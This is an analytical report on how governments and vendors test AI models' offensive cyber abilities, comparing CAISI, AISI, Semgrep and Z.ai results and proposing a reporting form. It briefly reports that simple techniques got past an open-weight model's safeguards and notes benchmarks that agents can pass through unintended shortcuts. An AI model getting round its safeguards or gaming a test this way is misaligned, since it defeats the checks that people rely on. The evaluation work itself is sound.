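CAISI discloses much more about its set-up than most vendors do, including the agent, budgets, safeguards and model version. But its table of scores has no column for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, so readers can't use it to check the two headline comparisons. More importantly for a comparison with Semgrep, none of CAISI's cyber tests requires a model to search a codebase for unlisted flaws, and none counts false alarms. CAISI also has a national interest in the result, since NIST describes the institute as a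 key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

### The UK institute: Mythos, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short tasks, such as exploiting a web application or reverse engineering, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack step by step. The best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

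Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

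Ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish 6 successes from 3. The Wilson intervals for the success rates are 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%. The same intervals apply to the two versions of Mythos Preview, so some of the apparent improvement between them could be luck. Two testers can also correctly report different results for "Mythos Preview" if they tested different versions.

AISI's short tasks couldn't separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 because they were no longer hard enough to show where either model starts to fail. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens.

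GLM-5.2's ability was well within what these tests can measure. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which agrees with CAISI's result. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled to keep a long plan going.

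GLM-5.2 was also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, it cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

### What governments can and can't test

The institutes' main advantage is their access to models. AISI tested Mythos Preview when only a few organisations could use it, and both institutes have tested closed models without their usual safeguards. Semgrep, by contrast, could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, and Appen got refusals from Fable. Private tests are less of an advantage, since Appen and Vercel also keep their answer keys secret. But AISI has been testing since 2023, so it can compare a new model with many older ones on the same tasks, which a vendor that starts with this year's models can't do.

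Tests with the safeguards switched off measure what a closed model can do, but ordinary customers get less. With an open-weight model, users can remove the safeguards themselves. The gap between the two in what an attacker can use may therefore be smaller than the gap in capability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to such models.

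Government testers have no special way to get the best out of a model. AISI says that it made no specific effort to do so with the open-weight models and probably underestimates them slightly. It also says that its results understate what the strongest models can do, because it used a simple agent and a token limit, and that these models were still improving on the ranges at 100 million tokens. Small choices can noticeably change scores. In CAISI's mathematics tests, scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that only told the model how to format its answer.

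Small samples also limit government tests. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July and estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of 2% to 40%. That overlaps with the interval for the April version of Mythos Preview, although Kimi K3 completed fewer steps on average (17 against 22). The cyber ranges also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a reliable result wouldn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

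### The results side by side

The security research firm Irregular reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in one of its test suites. GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

| Tester and model | Task | Harness and budget | Compared with | Score | Tester's conclusion |
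|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Reproduce a described flaw (CyberGym) | Claude Code, no time limit | Fable 5 with fallback | 84.5% v 83.8% | State of the art |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Build an exploit (ExploitBench) | Claude Code, 300 rounds | GLM-5.2 | 54.4% v 24.4% | More than doubled |
| Semgrep, GLM-5.3 | Find unlisted IDORs | Guided prompt, file tools | Opus 4.8 | F1 23.8% v 23.6% | Same quality, lower cost |
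| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Build an exploit (ExploitBench) | General agent, 300 messages | Opus 4.8 | 21.4% v 38.1% | Cyber ability like Opus 4.6 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Rewrite programs (PortBench) | General agent, 1M weighted tokens | Opus 4.8 | 41.7% v 60.7% | Weaker than Opus 4.6 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 2.5M tokens per attempt | Opus 4.6 | Similar | 4 months behind |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | 100M tokens per attempt | Opus 4.5 | Similar | Nearly 7 months behind |
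| Irregular, GLM-5.3 | 13 multi-stage attacks | – | Other open-weight models | 3 of 13 | Best open-weight result |

The only clear contradiction is between Z.ai and CAISI, and it concerns programming. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI placed it below the older Opus 4.6. They used different tests, but both made claims about the same general ability.

Z.ai and the governments reported similar ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2. The model scored 21.4% in CAISI's first report, 24% in the joint report six days later and 24.4% in Z.ai's table. Z.ai may have copied its figure from another source, since it describes a run only for GLM-5.3.

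Semgrep ranked GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.8 at finding missing permission checks, while CAISI ranked it below Opus 4.8 at building exploits. Both rankings could be right because they measure different skills. Semgrep also scored GLM-5.3 lower than GLM-5.2, while Z.ai reported large gains on CyberGym. Those results conflict only if CyberGym measures skill at finding vulnerabilities, as Z.ai's wording implies. Even then, Semgrep's three-point gap could be noise.

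News reports tend to lose these distinctions. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited Semgrep and another company, Graphistry, as finding GLM-5.2 "on par with leading U.S. models". Three weeks later, CAISI concluded that the model was significantly less capable than the strongest U.S. models. Either side of the argument over whether open-weight models have caught up could quote any of the testers.

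| Tester | Quoted for | Quoted against |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | GLM-5.3 trailed both by more than 20 points on ExploitBench |
| Semgrep | GLM-5.3 matched Opus 4.8 at a seventh of the cost | GLM-5.3 missed 86% of the known flaws, and Opus 5 missed 41% |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 matched a US model only four months older | GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview scored 57% |
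| AISI | The gap shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 | GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of an attack that Mythos Preview had finished |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 completed three multi-stage attacks | GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten |

All ten statements are accurate, but some soon went out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Z.ai used Claude Code and gave the model credit for every step it reached in any of three "revisions", which seem to be repeated attempts. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

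## What a standard report would have to contain

The developer, the vendor and the governments reached different conclusions about GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 mostly because they tested different things. These differences matter because companies and governments already use results like these to decide who gets a model and when, and even an accurate score can mislead them if it measures something other than what they need to know.

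### Decisions that may rest on a comparison

Some of these decisions are about releasing models. One of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access to Mythos Preview was the model's ability to build exploits, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol with a selection of test results and promised a fuller set once the model was broadly available, so anyone judging the preview had less evidence than the public would get later. Governments also test some models early, as the UK's AISI did with Mythos Preview, and then have to decide how to respond to the results.

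Outside audits are the newest use. On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity risks.
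2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. Each company is to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

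Mascellino's account of the two-page accord mentions no test or threshold for cyber capability, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. An auditor checking a claim that a model is weak at hacking will therefore have to choose a harness, answer key and scoring method, just as the vendors do. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a formal standard.

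### Three questions that need different tests

The decisions above call for at least three kinds of evidence.

| Question | Harness and budget | Safeguards | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model at its best? | The best harness available and a large budget | Off | Whether it ever succeeds, and on how hard a task |
| How capable is it in ordinary use? | What customers get, at typical settings | On | Success in a single run, and refusals |
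| Which product should a buyer choose? | The complete product | As sold | Real flaws, false alarms and cost on code like the buyer's |

When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it measured capability and refusals separately. It first measured capability with the closed models' safeguards off. It then ran ten ExploitBench tasks on the public versions and counted how many messages each model completed before it began to refuse. GLM-5.2 never refused, so its capability score is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary user can get from it on this kind of task, unlike the score of a closed model with strict safeguards.

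Neither measurement helps a buyer much. The security company depthfirst points out in *Introducing dfbench v1* that the standard CyberGym task doesn't measure precision in an open-ended audit or the cost of rechecking code as it changes. depthfirst was introducing its own benchmark, which does cover audits. The model with the best exploit score could produce too many false alarms for a small team.

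### What existing guidance covers

Several bodies have written guidance on testing language models, but none of the documents below deals with the main problems in vulnerability detection.

In January 2026 CAISI released a draft, NIST AI 800-2. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It applies to agents as well as plain models, and compliance is voluntary. CAISI accepted comments until the end of March.

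The most detailed advice on settings comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, the UK, Japan and the European Union. Its July document, which still linked to the NIST draft, separates two things that vendors often mix:

- Scoring should always be the same for every model.
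- Prompts and settings may differ between models, depending on the purpose. A prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one.

By this standard, Semgrep was wrong to use a model judge for Mythos and fixed rules for the other models, whatever the test was for. Using different harnesses could be acceptable in a test of what each model can do at its best.

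The network also asks testers to report the hosting service, reasoning effort, safeguards, number of trials and uncertainty, and to check any model judge against human judgements. Testers who adjust a prompt should do so on separate data, and the network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With a small answer key, this split leaves too few items for a precise score. A quarter of Semgrep's 144 flaws is 36, and a model that found 9 of them would have a 95% Wilson interval of 14% to 41%.

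The document's main weakness here is its scope. It leaves out agents, home-made benchmarks and the interpretation of results, but most vendor comparisons are home-made tests of agents. The network says many of its practices apply to agents anyway. The document also has no advice on duplicates or real flaws missing from the answer key.

The network notes that an appendix to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations by the companies it covers to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions, which would be hard to show with a test on 41 small practice applications. These requirements are general, so a tester still has to work out what they mean for a list of suspected flaws.

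Two other documents deal with narrower problems. NIST AI 800-3, which covers statistics, recommends a model that estimates each test item's difficulty and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. This would help distinguish a weak AI model from an unlucky choice of flaws. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers tests that an agent can pass without doing the intended task. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang used it in *CVE-Bench v2.0* to revise their benchmark for attacking web applications. The revision had to block shortcuts as well as legitimate routes to the goal that the scoring had not anticipated.

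### Two examples of disclosure

Anthropic's report on ExploitBench describes its test setup more fully than most vendor posts do. Cheng and colleagues explain that every model ran in an identical harness with a budget of 300 turns. In the Nudged variant, the harness warned models that were running out of turns and encouraged those that stopped too early to keep going; in the Baseline variant, it did neither. Each variant had three trials, and software did all the scoring. Anthropic ran its own models but gave the results and full transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them.

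These details let a reader interpret the headline result that Mythos Preview took full control of the target in 21 of 41 cases. The figure combines both variants, so the model had up to six attempts at each case. The 95% Wilson interval is wide, at 36% to 66%, but no other model took full control of any target in either variant of the same harness. The report's text still doesn't give the effort settings, the safeguards or an interval for this result.

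The same report's ExploitGym results come from a different setup, in which each model had two hours per task in the harness its developer recommends. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks by exploiting the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 solved 15. Counting every captured flag, including those reached through another flaw, raises the totals to 226 and 36. Mythos Preview's lead is about tenfold under the first rule and sixfold under the second. Readers can see this difference only because Cheng and colleagues publish both sets of counts.

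The September press release for CWE-bench contains some of what a standard report would need. In it, Collinear AI (2026) states that the benchmark has 100 unpublished tasks covering 54 types of weakness, and that a model's score is the share of tasks it passes on the first attempt. The company also discloses that it sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, and reports that 18 of the tasks were not solved by any model. Fable 5 scored highest, with 47% at maximum reasoning effort.

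The tasks are mainly about repairing flaws, so 47% is not a detection rate. The release doesn't include an interval (the Wilson interval is 38% to 57%) or information on whether Fable 5 passed any tasks to Opus 4.8, as it does by default in Anthropic's apps. Two months later, *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced a second version under the heading "More coverage, quality, and transparency".

### A reporting form

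The form below is based on the network's advice and on errors found in the 2026 comparisons. It is not an official standard.

| Field | What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, hosting service, effort setting, safeguards | Crediting one model with another's answers |
| Harness | Name and version, full prompt, tools, limits on time or spending | Mistaking a bigger budget or better software for a better model |
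| Code | Projects, languages, types of flaw, dates when the flaws and fixes became public | Extending a result to other software, or counting a remembered fix as skill |
| Answer key | Number of flaws, who compiled the list and how | Dividing by different totals, or favouring the tool whose findings made the key |
| Matching rule | Exact criteria, and the error rate of any model judge | Scoring one model more generously than another |
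| Raw counts | Findings that were matched, false, duplicate or unresolved | Treating unchecked findings as false, or hiding false alarms |
| Runs | Number of runs, how the tester combined them, intervals | Reading luck as a lead |
| Cost | Total spending behind the reported score | Pairing the best of several runs with the price of one |
| Refusals | Tasks that the model refused or passed to another model, and how they scored | Treating a blocked model as a weak one |
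| Interest | Who paid, who ran the test, what each of them sells | Taking a sales claim for a neutral result |

A model's name is often not enough to identify it. Semgrep's August table has a row for "Grok Latest", a name that could refer to a different model a month later. It also has three rows for Grok 4.6, with recall ranging from 17.4% to 23.5%, and two of them have the unexplained labels "Exacto" and "Nitro". GPT-5.6 Sol has an "ultra" mode in which the model hands parts of the work to subagents, so a score in that mode would partly measure OpenAI's built-in harness.

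Safeguards are easy to report, since a phrase can be enough. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet name the access programme under which they used each model in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study of AI-written security fixes by the password company 1Password. Readers can therefore tell that an ordinary customer might get different results.

Leaving out the time limit can make two models look closer than they are. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 130 ExploitGym cases, which seems close to Mythos Preview's 157, but Z.ai allowed up to six hours per case and Anthropic's test allowed two. Z.ai also used 869 cases instead of 898.

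Some testers already choose flaws by date to avoid testing a model's memory, though this leaves fewer flaws to use. For an updated test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money), Cheng and colleagues used only exploits reported after 1 January 2026, a date later than the training data of every model tested. This left 12 cases.

The raw counts let readers rescore the test by their own rules. For example, a model might report 60 findings on a test whose answer key lists 50 flaws. Twenty match the key, 15 are false, 5 are duplicates and 20 have not been checked. If all the unchecked findings are false, precision without the duplicates is 36% (20/55) and recall is 40% (20/50). If they are all real and distinct, adding them to the key raises precision to 73% (40/55) and recall to 57% (40/70). A report that gives only "36% precision" doesn't show readers that the unchecked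 findings were counted as false.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a table of agents that find and then repair flaws. Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash repaired 94% of the flaws it found, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 repaired 89%. The table also gives the counts, 29 of 31 and 42 of 47. But out of all 51 flaws in the test, Claude Code repaired 82% and Gemini CLI repaired 57%.

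The same table shows why the cost field has to cover all the spending behind a score. OpenSSF counts a flaw as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three trials, but the printed cost is the average for one trial, so reaching the printed success rates cost about three times as much. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a private test of finding and repairing flaws, lists cost, tokens and time beside each score. In November, Meta's model Wonder scored 80.4% and cost $3.66 per test, while GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% and cost $1.34.

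The interest field helps readers decide how much checking a result needs, and an entry in it doesn't discredit the result. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes a study as independent and then says that Checkmarx, which sells application security products, funded it. Checkmarx said it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions. The study found that at most 36% of the models' solutions both worked and avoided the flaw, which is the kind of result that helps sell such products.

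### The form applied to two tests

The table shows the form filled in using Semgrep's post of 25 August and Endor Labs' post of 30 June. "Blank" means the post's text doesn't give the information. Semgrep refers readers to its July post on Kimi K3 for the full set-up, so that post may contain some of the information missing here.

| Field | Semgrep, August | Johnson and Durieux, June |
|---|---|---|
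| Model | Names given, but no fixed version for "Grok Latest"; effort given only for Opus 4.7 and 4.8; safeguards blank | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5; effort and safeguards blank; models inside Endor Labs' scanner blank |
| Harness | Standard prompt for most, Claude Security for Mythos; limits blank | Models "prompted to find vulnerabilities directly"; prompt, tools and limits blank |
| Code | Four codebases, IDORs only; names, languages and dates blank | Eight projects, six languages, 106 types of flaw; full list of projects and dates blank |
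| Answer key | 275 labels that humans reviewed, 144 of them real flaws | Pooled from seven tools and a manual review by Endor Labs' researchers; size blank |
| Matching rule | Fixed rules, but a model judge for Mythos; criteria and error rate blank | Blank |
| Raw counts | 20 matched for Mythos; mostly percentages for the rest; duplicates and unresolved blank | 192 matched for its own scanner; mostly ratios for the rest; duplicates and unresolved blank |
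| Runs | Blank | "Multiple times"; number and intervals blank |
| Cost | Per run for most models; blank for Mythos | Blank |
| Refusals | Blank | Blank |
| Interest | Semgrep ran the test, sells a harness and points this out | Endor Labs ran the test and sells the winning scanner |

Semgrep reports more of what a standard report would need, and it leaves its own product out of the main tables because of the conflict of interest. However, it ranks Mythos among 17 configurations, and its tables list only 16. The missing configuration must have found more IDORs than Mythos, because Semgrep says 14 configurations did and the tables show 13.

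The blanks rule out several comparisons, including one between Opus 4.7's results in the two tests. It had a recall of 23.5% and a precision of 80.0% in Semgrep's test, and about 17% and 71.8% in Endor Labs'. Opus 4.7 may be better at finding IDORs than at finding flaws in general. Or Endor Labs may have used a lower effort setting, a weaker prompt or a stricter matching rule, or its pooled key may have contained more of the hard flaws. The posts don't give enough detail to tell which.

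A buyer who wants to compare the two AI products instead won't find a direct comparison in either company's post, although Endor Labs did test Semgrep's free rule-based scanner. Semgrep reports a recall of up to 72.2% with a harness, apparently its own, and Endor Labs reports 43.5% for its scanner. These figures are hard to compare because Semgrep's is for one type of flaw and Endor Labs' is for many, and each company compiled its own answer key.

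The form also can't show which model found flaws most cheaply. Semgrep reports that a run of Opus 4.7 cost $18.60, but Endor Labs reports no costs.

If the reports included the missing effort settings, prompts and matching rules, a reader could rule out some explanations for Opus 4.7's two scores. Comparing the products would still require a shared test, because the two companies tested different flaws.

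### A design that goes further

The obvious design would run every model on the same flaws twice, once in a common harness and once in the best harness available for that model. This would show how much each model gains from its own harness. Anthropic's report uses both approaches, but on different tasks, with a shared harness on ExploitBench and the developers' recommended ones on ExploitGym.

Suppose model A finds 30% of the flaws with the common harness and 35% with its best one, while model B finds 20% and 45%. A team that plans to use a simple prompt should choose A, but a government deciding whether to limit a release should worry more about B. A test with only one harness would mislead either the team or the government.

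The design needs some rules to keep it fair:

- The developer can propose a harness, and the tester can try others. All of them get the same spending limit, because otherwise the richest developer has an advantage.
- Anyone tuning a harness uses separate practice code, since the gains can shrink on new code, as Ceka and colleagues found with Opus 4.6.
- The test code stays private and includes repaired versions of the flawed code, so that a model can't do well by reporting everything.
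- Outside reviewers judge every finding that isn't in the answer key, without knowing which model reported it. They record separately whether it is a real bug and whether it is a vulnerability, because the answers can be very different, as they were for curl.
- Closed models run with their safeguards off for the question about capability and again with them on for the question about ordinary use.

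Comparing models on the same flaws also reduces the number of flaws a test needs. Suppose model A alone finds 20% of the flaws, model B alone finds 10%, and they get the same result on the rest. A test would need about 230 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference. If the models agree more often, with A alone finding 15% and B alone finding 5%, about 155 flaws would be enough. Semgrep's 144 is close to that. These figures assume the flaws are independent, but flaws in the same project tend to resemble each other, so a real test should use more flaws and draw them from many projects.

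Reviewing the findings would cost more than running the models. Testing ten models five times in each of two harnesses would take 100 scans. Even if every scan cost as much as Opus 5's did in Semgrep's August test ($22.23), the total would be about $2,200, although elaborate harnesses would cost more. If each scan produced 30 findings and two-thirds were repeats, reviewers would have 1,000 distinct findings to judge. At Appen's estimate of an hour per finding, that would take one person about half a year.

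NIST's AI Technology Evaluation could serve as a model. In this voluntary programme, NIST supplies test data that developers haven't seen, along with common metrics and scoring (Defense One, 2026). The programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Vulnerability detection isn't among the initial tasks, but NIST plans to add more.

### Objections

Some developers would object, often correctly, that a common harness understates their models. Endor Labs ran Fable 5 a second time in Cursor, a different coding tool, and the combination got the highest security score the company had measured up to then. In the ExploitBench results, the only model besides Mythos Preview to take full control of any target did so in 2 of 41 cases, and only in a proprietary harness. The second run, in each model's best available harness, partly corrects for this, but nobody can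 know whether a better harness is possible. Release decisions should therefore treat the higher of the two scores as a minimum for what the model can do.

It is also reasonable to worry that disclosure will leak the test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company stopped using that public coding benchmark partly because its contents had leaked into training data. But a tester can fill in most of the form, including the number of flaws, the matching rule, the raw counts and the number of runs, without revealing any code. Vals AI and Collinear AI both keep their tasks private and still report a good deal about them. The tester can report the dates and types of the flaws as totals, and could publish old tasks when it replaces them.

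Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A company like Endor Labs has spent money on prompts and analysis that competitors would copy. It could show these to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the version and the budget. The public would then have to trust the auditor, which raises Desai's question again. But trade secrets affect only one row of the form. Endor Labs could have given the size of its key, the number of runs and the precision of its scanner without helping a competitor.

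A different objection is that careful testing takes too long. Semgrep says that its results "age in weeks", and a model may be out of date before reviewers have judged 1,000 findings. Prices can change even faster than rankings. Endor Labs reports that in its coding test, Fable 5.2 matched Fable 5.1 on security but cost 72% less. Slow testing is a problem for buyers, who might do better with a small trial on their own code. For policy, the aging matters less if each round includes a few older models and keeps the same scoring. The new results then show how fast abilities are growing, even when the models in the previous round are no longer on sale. Reviewers can also reuse most of their work, because they don't need to judge a finding again when another model reports it.

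The last objection is that officials will want one number whatever the testers publish, because a law or contract may need a threshold and nobody can set one on a ten-row form. The number should then depend on the decision. Officials deciding whether to limit a model's release could use the success rate in the best harness with safeguards off, while a buyer could use the number of real flaws found per hour of checking.

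How readers should use the uncertainty also depends on what they are deciding. A model that fails all ten attempts at an attack has a measured success rate of 0%, but the 95% Wilson interval extends up to 28%. Someone deciding whether the model is safe to release should look at the upper end, while a buyer who is paying for results should look at the lower end.
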